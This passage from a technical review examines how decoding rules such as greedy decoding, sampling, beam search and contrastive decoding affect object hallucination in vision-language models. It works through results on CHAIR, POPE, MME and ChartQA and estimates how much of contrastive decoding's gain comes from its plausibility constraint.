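Suppose that at each of 100 steps, a model's top word is an object with a probability of 0.3, and that 40 of those objects are absent from the image. Greedy decoding is then right 60 times. Direct sampling picks the top word 30% of the time and another word otherwise. If the other words fit the image half the time, sampling is right about 53 times. If they fit 80% of the time, because most are synonyms or other visible objects, sampling is right about 74 times. Greedy decoding makes the same 40 errors at the same low probability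 in both cases.

Sampled captions show how often the unlikely words were wrong, but not whether the most likely word at those steps would have been right. Both may be wrong when the language prior favours an object that isn't in the image.

Xiao and Wang's formula for the chance of hallucination would answer this question for a single step, but it requires judging every word in the vocabulary, which they concede is hard to automate. They therefore also changed the decoding, using a version of beam search that ranks partial captions by log probability minus a penalty for uncertainty. This reduced hallucination but lowered scores on standard measures of caption quality. Penalizing disagreement between copies of the model gave a better trade-off than penalizing total entropy.

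## What happens to the answer after an unlikely word is drawn

### Short answers

When an answer is short, the drawn word may be the whole answer, leaving no later words to correct it. Chen and colleagues examined 177 ChartQA questions that greedy decoding answered correctly and sampling answered wrongly. In 43.4% of these cases, the sampled answer was a number more than 20% off. Another 8.5% gave the wrong type of answer to a question that did not ask for a number, and only 2.5% were near-misses. Sampling changed 2.6 to 26000, 79 to "Yes", 1.0 to "Unanswerable" and "Light Blue" to "Gray".

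Numbers are especially vulnerable to an unlikely draw. Suppose a model is writing 2.6 one character at a time. If it draws "6" instead of a decimal point after the "2", no later token can bring the number below 26.

Chen and colleagues selected these cases because greedy decoding was right, so the cases cannot show how often sampling corrects a greedy error. Overall accuracy reflects both the errors sampling introduces and those it corrects. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL model scored 83.12% on ChartQA with greedy decoding and 76.14% with direct sampling. Sampling could have caused that 7-point drop by changing 7% of the answers from right to wrong and correcting none, or by changing 10% from right to wrong and correcting 3%.

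The scoring also helps explain why near-misses were so rare. It allows differences in format, so most equivalent answers would have counted as correct and never entered the sample.

Chen and colleagues describe the errors as drift into the low-probability tail, but they sorted the wrong answers by content, which does not show how improbable each one was. "Gray" may well have been the model's second most probable answer, which direct sampling draws more often than any answer except the most probable one.

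### How one wrong word leads to others

The drawn word becomes part of the input at every later step, without any record of whether its probability was 2% or 98%. If the model draws "candle" for the earlier photograph of a plate and a mug, words such as "flame" and "glow" become more likely because they often appear near "candle" in text, an effect researchers call snowballing.

One unlikely draw may lead to several false words that each have a high probability. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) found that, in a text-only Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, the first token of a hallucinated passage was easier to detect from the model's probabilities than the tokens after it, though this varied a lot between responses. If captions behave the same way, a study that counts only improbable words as sampling errors would miss some of the false words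 that follow an unlikely draw.

In *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested snowballing by planting false statements. For each of 4,973 questions about photographs, they had ChatGPT write a description of the photograph that contradicted the correct answer. They then presented the description to a vision-language model as its own earlier reply and asked the question. The table compares accuracy in these conversations with accuracy on the questions alone.

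| Model | Question alone | After a false description |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion) | 71.24% | 14.96% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion) | 72.07% | 14.74% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 77.94% | 20.03% |
| CogVLM | 75.17% | 2.63% |
| GPT-4V | 60.49% | 52.00% |

The smaller LLaVA-1.5 seems to take its answer from the earlier text whenever that text contains one, whether or not it matches the picture. When the description was accurate, the model scored 89.28%, well above its score with the photograph alone. It still scored 65.35% when the earlier exchange had nothing to do with the question, so the extra text alone does not explain the drop.

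GPT-4V's performance dropped much less, and it sometimes pointed out the false statement. The measured drop may be too small, because GPT-4V refused to answer about 12% of the questions when they were asked on their own. The open models are old, so their losses are weak evidence about current systems.

The test is also harsher than ordinary captioning because the planted text answers the question outright. For example, it may falsely describe the trousers as red before the model is asked "What color are the trousers?" This tests whether a model repeats a false claim, which is easier to provoke than getting it to invent a knife because it has already invented a fork. ChatGPT wrote the descriptions, so they may also contain statements that the tested model would hardly ever produce.

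In a smaller pilot, Zhong and colleagues avoided this second problem by asking GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 about hallucinations in the models' own descriptions. Of the questions that the models could answer correctly when asked separately, more than 59% now got an answer that agreed with the earlier hallucination.

A separate group led from the University of Michigan ran the opposite experiment, replacing a model's errors with correct answers (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024, *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*). They drew boxes around five objects in a picture and had the model name them in order, choosing from 50 categories. They either left the model's own earlier answers in the text or replaced them with the correct ones. On images outside the training data, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA named 27.41% of randomly chosen objects correctly with its own answers in the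 text and 35.65% with the correct ones.

Copying could explain some of that gain, because a picture often contains several objects of the same kind. In another test, the first four objects shared a category and the fifth belonged to a different one. After four correct answers, LLaVA models almost always repeated the earlier category for the fifth object, and accuracy on it fell to nearly zero. When the researchers asked about the fifth object on its own, accuracy was 23.35%.

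The better comparison uses sets of five different objects, where repeating an earlier answer is always wrong. Correct earlier answers still raised accuracy on these sets from 8.37% to 14.80%. The first answer has nothing before it, so the whole gain must come from the other four, which improved by about 8 percentage points on average. Accuracy was higher still, at 23.41%, when the model named each object in a separate conversation, so earlier errors explain only part of the difficulty of naming several objects in one answer.

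An early error can also steer the model toward the correct answer. In one example from He and colleagues, a caption of a skin lesion wrongly mentioned signs of blood vessels, which led the model to consider a common benign growth, the correct diagnosis. The accurate caption led it to diagnose cancer.

### Snowballing after greedy errors

Greedy decoding can also lead to a chain of errors when the most likely word is wrong. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, tested this by changing one sentence of a caption. They had the model sample five versions of the second sentence, used an object detector to pick one that named no objects missing from the image, and let the model continue from there. The later sentences named fewer absent objects and more real ones than those in ordinary greedy captions. Changing only the third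 sentence in the same way had a similar effect.

This is the most direct evidence that snowballing happens within captions, and the baseline involved no random draws. But the replacement sentence may have differed from the original in other ways, such as naming fewer things or describing a different part of the picture, and those differences could explain some of the later improvement.

Peng and colleagues also applied the check to every sentence. For LLaVA-1.5, the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52.7% to 33.5%, and the share of wrong object mentions from 27.9% to 17.6%. These reductions include both the errors that the detector removed directly and the later errors that this prevented, so they overstate the effect of snowballing alone.

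None of these experiments compares what follows a greedy error with what follows an unlikely draw, and the two could differ. A greedy error is usually something the model rates as probable in such a scene, like a fork beside a plate, and the same learned associations make a knife likely to come next. An unlikely draw may fit the scene so poorly that the model soon stops mentioning it, or it may start a new topic.

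If both kinds of error cause the same number of later errors, snowballing increases the difference in error counts between decoding rules but doesn't change their ratio. For example, if greedy decoding makes 10 initial errors in a batch of captions, sampling makes 14, and every two initial errors lead to one more, the totals are 15 and 21. The difference grows from 4 errors to 6.

### Why invented objects come late

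Snowballing would make errors more frequent later in a caption, and several studies have found that pattern. Sun and colleagues examined M-HalDetect, a set of 16,000 InstructBLIP captions in which people had marked the inaccurate passages, and found most of these passages in the later parts of the captions. Peng and colleagues saw the same trend on 300 COCO images, except that both real and invented objects became rarer in roughly the last tenth of the text, where models tend to sum up the mood of the scene.

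Human labels matter here because automatic ones can exaggerate how much hallucination increases later in an answer. In *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2025), vision-language models used as hallucination detectors tended to rate early sentences as correct whether or not they were. Late position also makes other warning signs harder to identify, as Zohrabi and colleagues showed for attention.

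Sun and colleagues suggest two causes, snowballing and a fixed answer pattern that models learn during training. For example, LLaVA-1.5 typically opens with "This image features" and starts a later paragraph with "In addition to". If the picture is simple, the model may have already described everything in it by then, but the sentence still needs another object.

Zheng, Qian and colleagues, in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, asked whether length itself is to blame. They had three open models describe 500 COCO images and recorded where in each caption the hallucinated objects appeared. They then changed the task in two ways:

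- They cropped each image to a central square with about a third of the original area.
- They put two sentences describing the image into the prompt and asked the model for other details.

Cropping the picture and naming its obvious objects in the prompt both moved hallucinations towards the start of the caption, and adding more sentences to the prompt moved them further. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate when they have mentioned everything they can recognize but keep generating text to complete a full and coherent description. Both changes leave the model fewer objects to mention, so it reaches that point sooner.

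The cropping result is stronger than the prompt result because cropping adds no text. The sentences in the prompt come before the caption, so an object near the start of the caption may follow as much text as one in the middle did without them. The amount of preceding text could therefore still explain the prompt result. But Zheng and colleagues measured position as a fraction of caption length, so a change in caption length could also have shifted the figures.

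Another of their findings suggests that chance plays a limited part in hallucination. They gave the models five different prompts for each image and checked which hallucinated objects recurred. On average, about 30% of the hallucinations were objects that appeared under only one prompt. A very improbable word would rarely turn up under several prompts, so most of the hallucinations are probably objects to which the model consistently assigns a high probability given the image.

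Snowballing can also start when a model has nothing left to describe and invents an object, which then makes related objects more likely. Length alone seems a poor explanation, because Chen and colleagues found that an object's place in the five-object test had little effect on whether the model got it wrong. But that sequence was far shorter than a caption.

### How small risks add up

Even if the risk stayed the same throughout, longer captions would more often contain an error. Suppose that each object mention has a probability $q$ of naming something absent, independently of the others. A caption with $m$ mentions then contains at least one absent object with probability

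$$1-(1-q)^m$$

| Risk per mention | 5 mentions | 10 mentions | 20 mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

The risk per mention corresponds to CHAIR-I, and the other columns correspond to CHAIR-S. For captions with 20 mentions, raising the risk from 1% to 2% adds one point to CHAIR-I but 15 points to CHAIR-S. Raising it from 10% to 11% adds only about 2.5 points to CHAIR-S, because most captions already contain an error.

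The same arithmetic applies to strong models. In a study by Saito and colleagues, human annotators found an error of some kind in 6.5% of the sentences that GPT-5 wrote about images, compared with 26.6% for an older captioning model, ShareGPT. If errors were independent, 42% of GPT-5's eight-sentence captions and 92% of ShareGPT's would contain at least one.

Measured scores show a milder version of the leverage. Greedy captions from LLaVA-1.5 had a CHAIR-S of 52.2% and a CHAIR-I of 14.6%. Zheng and colleagues' correction method lowered CHAIR-S by 10.6 points and CHAIR-I by 2.7. With 20 independent mentions per caption, a CHAIR-I of 14.6% would have implied a CHAIR-S of about 96%. Either the captions had far fewer mentions that CHAIR could count, or the errors were concentrated in some of the captions. Difficult images, repeated mentions of the same invented object and snowballing would all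 concentrate errors in this way.

Snowballing therefore raises CHAIR-I but not CHAIR-S. Suppose that each of 20 mentions in a caption has a 1% chance of starting an error, and that every such error brings exactly one more. CHAIR-I roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%, but CHAIR-S stays at about 18% because the second error falls in a caption that already had one. If the additional errors had arisen independently, CHAIR-S would have risen to 33%. A decoding rule that starts errors in error-free captions will raise CHAIR-S much more than one that only adds errors to captions that already have them, even when CHAIR-I rises by the same amount.

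## Does changing only the decoding rule change hallucination rates?

Changing only the decoding rule changes hallucination rates in most controlled comparisons, but by widely varying amounts. In the cleanest experiments, one model gets the same images and prompt, and only the decoding rule changes. In one such experiment, Bendre and colleagues had three open models describe 500 COCO images with both greedy decoding and direct sampling. The prompt was "Describe this image in detail." and the captions could be up to 1,024 tokens long.

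| Model | CHAIR-S, greedy | CHAIR-S, sampling | CHAIR-I, greedy | CHAIR-I, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion) | 50.0% | 57.4% | 13.9% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) | 22.8% | 31.2% | 7.3% | 10.4% |
| InternVL3 (8 billion) | 29.4% | 33.5% | 8.1% | 9.1% |

Sampling raised both measures for all three models, but most of the hallucination remained without it. Switching from direct sampling to greedy decoding produced only 12% to 27% fewer captions that mentioned an object not in the image.

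With 500 images, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two such rates is about six percentage points if the two sets of captions are independent. The CHAIR-S gaps for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL are larger than that, and the gap for InternVL3 is smaller. The true margin is probably narrower, because both sets of captions describe the same images, and the same images are hard under either rule.

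### A smaller effect in another test

Yin and colleagues found a much smaller difference. CHAIR-S rose from 21.6% with greedy decoding to 23.2% with direct sampling, and CHAIR-I rose from 7.2% to 7.7%. The greedy rate is less than half of what Bendre and colleagues measured for LLaVA-1.5.

Caption length could explain both facts, since shorter captions have a lower CHAIR-S and give sampling fewer chances to introduce an error. This can't be confirmed because Yin and colleagues do not state the model, prompt or length limit for their CHAIR test, but the numbers are compatible with it. If every object mention carried the same independent risk, the greedy results would imply about 4.6 countable mentions per caption for Bendre and colleagues' LLaVA-1.5 and 3.3 for Yin and colleagues' model. The risk per mention was also about half as high for Yin and colleagues' model, as expected if its captions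 stop before the later sentences, where invented objects are most common.

However, a less error-prone model would produce similar greedy scores. Qwen2.5-VL's greedy scores were 22.8% and 7.3%, almost the same as Yin and colleagues', but sampling raised its CHAIR-S by 8.4 points, compared with 1.6 points in their results.

### Top-p and beam search

*The Hidden Life of Tokens* (Li et al.) compares greedy decoding with beam search (five beams) and top-p sampling (p = 0.9, temperature 1) on captions of up to 512 tokens. Each cell gives CHAIR-S, then CHAIR-I.

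| Model | Greedy decoding | Beam search | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46.4% / 12.1% | 49.0% / 12.5% | 53.2% / 15.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 38.0% / 10.7% | 37.8% / 10.7% | 46.6% / 13.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 35.2% / 10.7% | 33.0% / 11.0% | 34.8% / 11.2% |
| Shikra | 56.8% / 14.8% | 53.8% / 14.4% | 56.4% / 15.9% |

For LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, top-p raised CHAIR-S by 6.8 and 8.6 points over greedy decoding. Top-p removes the least likely tokens, so these extra errors began with tokens probable enough to be kept. For MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, CHAIR-S was 0.4 points lower with top-p, a negligible difference. CHAIR-I still rose slightly for both, which would happen if the extra errors fell mostly in captions that already contained an error.

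Beam search and greedy decoding have similar hallucination rates, and neither is consistently lower. Beam search had a lower CHAIR-S than greedy decoding for three of these four models, but a higher one for four of the five that Zohrabi and colleagues tested. Both studies included MiniGPT-4, and beam search had the lower score in one and the higher score in the other.

Fieback and colleagues compared top-p with beam search on a larger set of 5,000 COCO images. CHAIR-I fell from 10.4% to 7.6% for InstructBLIP and from 30.2% to 25.3% for mPLUG-Owl when beam search replaced top-p. However, only beam search ran with a repetition penalty of 1.5, which lowers the scores of tokens already in the text, so these figures don't isolate the decoding rule. The penalty might have raised CHAIR-I, hiding part of beam search's advantage, by pushing a model towards new and possibly invented objects or by removing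 repeat mentions, which are more often of real objects. It could also have lowered CHAIR-I in other ways. Li and colleagues' results for InstructBLIP show a similar drop, from 13.1% to 10.7%.

### Answers rated by a language model

CHAIR checks only 80 kinds of object. Chen and colleagues, who recommend greedy decoding for visual questions, also ran two tests in which GPT-4o judged whole answers. They ran Sun and colleagues' 96-question MMHal-Bench (which their paper calls MM-HallBench) on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. They ran CapArena, the captioning test in which greedy decoding beat every sampling rule, on the 7-billion-parameter version at temperature 1.

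| Decoding rule | Hallucination rate, MMHal-Bench | Score, CapArena | Average caption length, CapArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 34% | 11.8 | 149 |
| Beam search | 34% | not tested | not tested |
| ε-sampling | 35% | 0.7 | 157 |
| Temperature only | 36% | −7.2 | 156 |
| Top-p | 36% | 2.2 | 155 |
| η-sampling | 38% | 0.8 | 161 |
| Top-k | 42% | 5.2 | 158 |
| Min-p | 43% | 5.8 | 154 |

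On MMHal-Bench, greedy decoding and beam search tied for the lowest hallucination rate, at 34% of 96 questions, while the worst rule reached 43%. That is a difference of about eight answers (33 versus 41), and ε-sampling produced only one more hallucinated answer than greedy decoding. If the answers are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two rates in this range is about 14 points, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst rules.

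The ranking of the decoding rules is another reason to suspect that the differences are due to chance. If improbable tokens caused the errors, top-k and min-p should have lowered the hallucination rate, because they remove such tokens. Yet both had higher rates than sampling with temperature alone, which removes none.

Changing the decoding rule did help on CapArena. Every truncation rule beat direct sampling, by 8 to 13 points, and greedy decoding beat it by 19. Truncation therefore closed roughly 40% to 70% of the gap between direct sampling and greedy decoding. With 600 images and three opponents per image, greedy decoding's six-point lead over min-p could partly be luck, but its 19-point lead over direct sampling is too large for that. However, the score reflects overall caption quality, so a caption can lose a comparison as easily for an awkward sentence as for an invented object.

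Results were similar for general answer quality on LLaVA-Bench, a set of 60 questions about varied pictures. In Bendre and colleagues' tests, greedy decoding scored 6.0 points higher than direct sampling for LLaVA-1.5, 9.7 higher for Qwen2.5-VL and 3.0 higher for InternVL3. The wording differed far more than the scores did. On average, only 34% to 40% of the distinct tokens in a greedy answer and a sampled answer to the same question appeared in both, so most of the rewording did not greatly reduce answer quality.

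### Caption length

Greedy captions might have a lower CHAIR-S simply because they are shorter. On CapArena, greedy decoding produced the shortest captions, 5% shorter than those from direct sampling.

The difference in caption length explains little of the drop in Qwen2.5-VL's CHAIR-S, from 31.2% with direct sampling to 22.8% with greedy decoding. If every object mention carried the same independent risk, that drop would require 31% fewer mentions. Having 5% fewer would lower CHAIR-S only to about 30%. Errors are more common late in a caption, so the missing text may have been riskier than average, but even at three times the average risk, removing it would have lowered CHAIR-S only to about 27%.

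This estimate combines two experiments on the same model with different images, because Bendre and colleagues don't report caption lengths with their CHAIR results. For LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3, greedy captions would need 19% and 15% fewer object mentions to account for the whole gap. CHAIR-I fell for all three models, which supports the same conclusion, because it divides by the number of object mentions and so mentioning fewer objects doesn't automatically lower it.

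Fieback and colleagues counted objects directly. Multiplying their counts by CHAIR-I gives the approximate number of real and invented objects in an average caption:

| Model and rule | All objects | Real | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, top-p | 5.6 | 5.0 | 0.58 |
| InstructBLIP, beam search | 5.1 | 4.7 | 0.39 |
| mPLUG-Owl, top-p | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl, beam search | 6.7 | 5.0 | 1.7 |

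With beam search, InstructBLIP's captions mentioned 6% fewer real objects and about a third fewer hallucinated ones. mPLUG-Owl's mentioned slightly more real objects and almost a fifth fewer hallucinated ones. In both models, beam search reduced hallucinated objects much more selectively than ending the caption early, though the repetition penalty may have contributed.

### Yes/no questions

Answer length hardly matters on POPE because each answer is one word. Yin and colleagues found that direct sampling lowered accuracy on the COCO questions by 3.4 to 3.5 points for LLaVA-1.5 and by 0.8 to 1.7 points for QwenVL.

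Accuracy combines two errors, though, and only one is hallucination. A false "yes" claims that an absent object is there, while a false "no" overlooks a real one. The two can be separated using the share of "yes" answers, which Yin and colleagues also report. Let $h$ be the share of present objects that get a "yes" and $f$ the share of absent objects that get one. Half the questions are about each kind, so the overall share of "yes" answers is $y = (h+f)/2$ and accuracy is $a = (h+1-f)/2$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

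$$f = y - a + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

For LLaVA-1.5, this works out as follows:

| Split | Accuracy, greedy | Accuracy, sampling | False "yes", greedy | False "yes", sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.1% | 83.6% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Popular | 85.8% | 82.4% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Adversarial | 83.6% | 80.2% | 9.0% | 13.0% |

Sampling raised the hallucination rate by about four percentage points over greedy decoding on every split. That tripled the rate when the absent objects were random, but raised it by less than half when they were objects that usually appear alongside those in the picture. The relative increase was smaller on those questions because greedy decoding already got many more of them wrong, and they are where the language prior should cause the most errors. Sampling also made the model miss more of the objects that were present, 26.6% instead of about 23.8%.

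Yin and colleagues reported larger losses on the other two image collections in POPE. Across all nine combinations of collection and split, direct sampling lowered accuracy by 3.4 to 6.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and by 2.8 to 5.8 points for the 13-billion-parameter version.

Li and colleagues tested top-p sampling on POPE, and Chen and colleagues reproduce the averages. Compared with greedy decoding, accuracy fell by 2.4 points for Shikra, 3.5 for LLaVA-1.5, 5.5 for InstructBLIP and 16.2 for MiniGPT-4, which scored 60.6% on a test where guessing gets 50%. If a model's yes/no answers are calibrated, sampling can lower its accuracy by at most 12.5 points, which is less than MiniGPT-4 lost. MiniGPT-4 may have been right more often than its probabilities implied, or it may have written longer replies, in which a random draw could do more damage.

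Differences of this size can distort comparisons between methods. In *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose reducing hallucination by adjusting a model's internal activations. (They are not the Yin and colleagues who tested sampling.) They report that this raises LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the COCO questions from 81.4% to 86.8%, and say they ran their experiments at temperature 0. But Bendre and colleagues measured 85.5% for the unmodified model with greedy decoding. Their 81.4% baseline is closer to the 82.1% that LLaVA-1.5 averaged with direct sampling. If the baseline did come from sampling, about four of the 5.4 points are due to the decoding rule.

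MME, a broader set of yes/no questions, is especially sensitive to random draws. It has two questions about each image, and its score adds the share of correct answers to the share of images with both answers correct. If a model gets 90% of answers right and its errors are independent, it gets both right on 81% of images. If its accuracy falls to 86%, that share falls to about 74%. In Yin and colleagues' test, direct sampling reduced the perception score from 1,475 to 1,282, out of a possible 2,000.

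### Temperature

All the tests so far compare greedy decoding with sampling at one setting. Chen and colleagues also varied the temperature on ChartQA. Accuracy there counts any wrong answer, including a slip in arithmetic, so it is a broader measure than hallucination. These are the averages of four runs with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, which scored 83.1% with greedy decoding:

| Temperature | Temperature only | Top-k | Top-p |
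|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | not reported | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| 0.7 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 81.1% |
| 1.0 | 76.1% | 76.1% | 78.9% |
| 1.5 | not reported | 66.3% | 63.3% |
| 2.0 | 48.3% | 51.9% | 47.7% |

At a temperature of 0.3, sampling was within a point of greedy decoding, but at 2.0 it lost more than 30 points. Losses grow this quickly because a high temperature shifts probability from the likely tokens to the many unlikely ones. For example, if the right token has a probability of 0.9 and a hundred wrong ones have 0.001 each, a temperature of 2 reduces the right token's probability to 0.23.

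At temperature 1, however, sampling from the deep tail did not measurably reduce accuracy on this benchmark. Top-k sampling, which kept only the 20 or 50 most likely tokens, was exactly as accurate as sampling from the full vocabulary, so the seven-point loss must have come almost entirely from tokens near the top of the ranking. Top-p sampling, which removes more tokens when the model is confident, recovered 2.8 of those points.

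On CapArena, by contrast, top-k scored 12 points higher than direct sampling, probably because captions are longer. Suppose the tokens outside the top 50 have a combined probability of 2% at each step. A two-token answer then has about a 4% chance of containing one, while a 150-token caption contains three on average. Sampling these tokens would therefore be a serious problem mainly in long descriptions. The CapArena test used the larger version of Qwen2.5-VL, but model size is unlikely to explain the difference, because top-k also had no effect on that version's ChartQA accuracy at temperature 1.

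Greedy decoding also did better in most of Chen and colleagues' other tests. They compared it with the best sampling rule for every combination of three models, three benchmarks and three temperatures. In 24 of the 27 cases, greedy decoding scored higher by more than the standard deviation between runs. The three exceptions, all with LLaVA-1.5, were a tie and the small top-p win on MMMU, and a near-tie on BLINK (39.8% for top-k, 39.9% for greedy decoding). The comparison slightly favored the sampling rules, because Chen and colleagues tried several cutoffs for each and reported the best.

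Beam search did worse than greedy decoding on ChartQA, with 81.0% to 81.4% accuracy depending on how many partial answers it kept. Improbable words alone do not easily explain this result. Beam search makes no random draws and usually finds whole answers to which the model assigns a higher probability, so under that explanation it should have been right at least as often as greedy decoding.

### Larger and newer models

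None of the models in these comparisons has more than 13 billion parameters. Bendre and colleagues' results don't show that better models are less affected by sampling. Qwen2.5-VL hallucinated far less than the older LLaVA-1.5, yet sampling increased its CHAIR-S by 37%, compared with 15% for LLaVA-1.5. A similar proportional increase would matter even for a very accurate model, because small risks add up over a long caption.

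By contrast, in Gazak and colleagues' tests of commercial models, sampling worsened GPT-4o's performance but caused no measurable loss in the newer models. However, the questions were about coloured points and needed only short answers, with no everyday objects to invent. A model could do well on them and still mention objects that aren't in the image when writing a long description, such as a fork on a dinner table.

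### How to measure the effect properly

A decisive experiment would have several models, old and new, describe the same images with the same prompt, changing only the decoding rule. About 2,000 images per rule would give the usual 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference in CHAIR-S at rates around 30%. Most of the tests above used 500. Comparing the rules image by image would reduce the number needed.

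Four rules would separate the possible causes:

- Greedy decoding gives the rate without random draws.
- Top-k with k = 2 adds only the second most likely token.
- Top-k with k = 50 adds other fairly likely tokens.
- Direct sampling adds the tail.

The increase from each rule to the next would show how much hallucination comes from that part of the ranking. People would need to check every claim in the captions, because CHAIR would miss too many errors. The researchers would also have to count the real objects that each caption names and compare captions at equal lengths.

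Even this would not show what the model would have written in place of a particular wrong word. To find out, the researchers could pause a sampled caption wherever the sampled token differs from the most likely one, make a copy that uses the most likely token, and finish both versions with greedy decoding. Checking a random selection of these pairs would show how often sampling replaces a right word with a wrong one, how often it does the reverse, and how many later errors follow in each case.

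## How much of contrastive decoding's gain comes from cutting off unlikely words?

The best-known contrastive decoding methods subtract the scores that the model gives with a degraded input, and they also apply the plausibility constraint, which deletes improbable tokens. Researchers have often compared these methods with direct sampling, which deletes nothing, so an improvement could come from the subtraction, which is meant to counter the language prior, or from the deletion. If deletion alone produces most of the gain, most of the errors that these methods remove came from unlikely words.

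### What the constraint deletes

At each step, the constraint keeps token $i$ only if

$$p_i \ge \beta \max_j p_j$$

where the probabilities are those the model gives with the original image. With β at 0 every token stays, and with β at 1 only the most probable one does, apart from ties.

Let the top token have probability $c$. All the others share $1-c$, so none of them can survive if $1-c$ is less than $\beta c$, which means

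$$c > \frac{1}{1+\beta}$$

With β at 0.1, the usual value, this threshold is 90.9%. Above it, sampling becomes greedy decoding, as it did in the cell-phone example. The threshold falls to 83.3% when β is 0.2 and to 66.7% when β is 0.5.

The constraint may do little when competing words are above its threshold. If a model gives "No" a probability of 85% and "Yes" 15%, both answers stay. In a caption, if the top token has a probability of 30%, as many as 23 others can remain.

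### The constraint alone on yes/no questions

Yin and colleagues applied the constraint to ordinary sampling, without subtraction, and compared it with three contrastive methods that also sample under the same constraint. The table shows the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 7B on POPE questions about GQA images.

| Decoding | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 83.8% | 77.3% | 75.1% |
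| Constraint alone | 85.4% | 78.6% | 76.3% |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | 85.2% | 78.1% | 75.8% |
| Self-introspective decoding | 84.9% | 78.4% | 76.3% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 86.6% | 78.7% | 76.4% |
| Greedy decoding | 89.4% | 84.0% | 80.9% |

The constraint alone did at least as well as two of the three methods. The third, visual contrastive decoding, beat it by 0.1 to 1.2 points across all nine comparisons, including those with the larger LLaVA-1.5 and with QwenVL. On average, visual contrastive decoding gained 2.0 points over direct sampling and the constraint gained 1.4, about 70% as much. Yin and colleagues conclude that the constraint accounts for nearly all the gains, which slightly overstates its share for visual contrastive decoding.

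They also describe the constraint as turning sampling into greedy decoding, but on these questions it closed only 19% to 29% of the gap between the two. This is because the constraint cuts off the less likely answer to a yes/no question only when the model is more than 90.9% sure of the other. If the model is calibrated, sampling loses the most accuracy relative to greedy decoding at 75% confidence, where the constraint keeps both answers.

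On POPE's other two image collections, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 gets the same results with instruction contrastive decoding as with the constraint alone. Accuracy, F1 and the share of "yes" answers match to the decimal in all six comparisons. Separate random runs are very unlikely to agree that closely, so either the subtraction had no effect in those runs or somebody copied a set of figures. These comparisons shouldn't count as six more cases in which the constraint explains a method's gain.

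The original paper on visual contrastive decoding already hinted at the same result. Leng and colleagues varied β on the perception part of MME with the subtraction on. LLaVA-1.5 scored 1,299 without the constraint and 1,279 with direct sampling, a difference well within the variation between runs. The score rose to 1,341 with β at 0.1 and to 1,474 with β at 0.5. In Yin and colleagues' test, greedy decoding without subtraction scored 1,475. Leng and colleagues took the trend as a sign that the constraint was important to their method, but it also suggests that the subtraction contributed little.

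### What the subtraction does under greedy decoding

A greedy baseline already takes the most probable token, so a contrastive method can no longer gain by deleting unlikely ones. Yin and colleagues found that visual contrastive decoding then mainly moved answers from "No" to "Yes". Their figures for accuracy and the share of "yes" answers imply the following rates for LLaVA-1.5:

| Questions | Decoding | Accuracy | Present objects found | False "yes" |
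|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | greedy | 87.1% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| COCO, random | greedy with contrast | 88.6% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| GQA, adversarial | greedy | 80.9% | 84.9% | 23.1% |
| GQA, adversarial | greedy with contrast | 78.0% | 91.3% | 35.3% |

On the COCO questions, accuracy rose while false claims that an object was there more than tripled. The model had been too reluctant to say "yes", so pushing it toward "yes" gained more correct answers than it lost. On the GQA questions, the model already said "yes" too often, and the same push lowered accuracy. In Leng and colleagues' own greedy test on the random COCO questions, the reported precision and recall imply that false "yes" answers also rose, from 2.1% to 7.6%. Making a model miss fewer objects can be useful, but it isn't a reduction in hallucination.

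Simpler methods did as well as contrastive decoding. Yin and colleagues changed the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" were close, which raised accuracy on the COCO questions to 89.6%. Bendre and colleagues added one fixed number to the score of "Yes" on all 9,000 COCO questions. The best number gave an accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding and 85.9% for the best contrastive method. They chose the number using the same questions they measured accuracy on, which inflates the result, but only slightly, because tuning a single number leaves little room for overfitting.

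### Looking inside the model

A fixed number contains no information about any particular picture, so Bendre and colleagues tested whether the push from contrastive decoding does. They took the questions that LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes", about 260 wrongly and 3,453 correctly, and ranked them by how strongly each method pushed the answer away from "Yes". A method that targets hallucination should put the wrong answers near the top.

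Visual contrastive decoding had an AUROC of 52.3%, with a confidence interval that included the 50% expected by chance. It pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers further towards "Yes". An artificial push designed to target wrong answers scored 88%, so the test could have detected a real effect.

The model's internal activations contained information about whether the object was in the picture. By layer 8 of 32, a simple classifier trained on them could detect the object's presence with an AUROC of 95.8%. But the run with the degraded input retained much of this information too, so subtracting one run from the other cancelled some of what the method needed.

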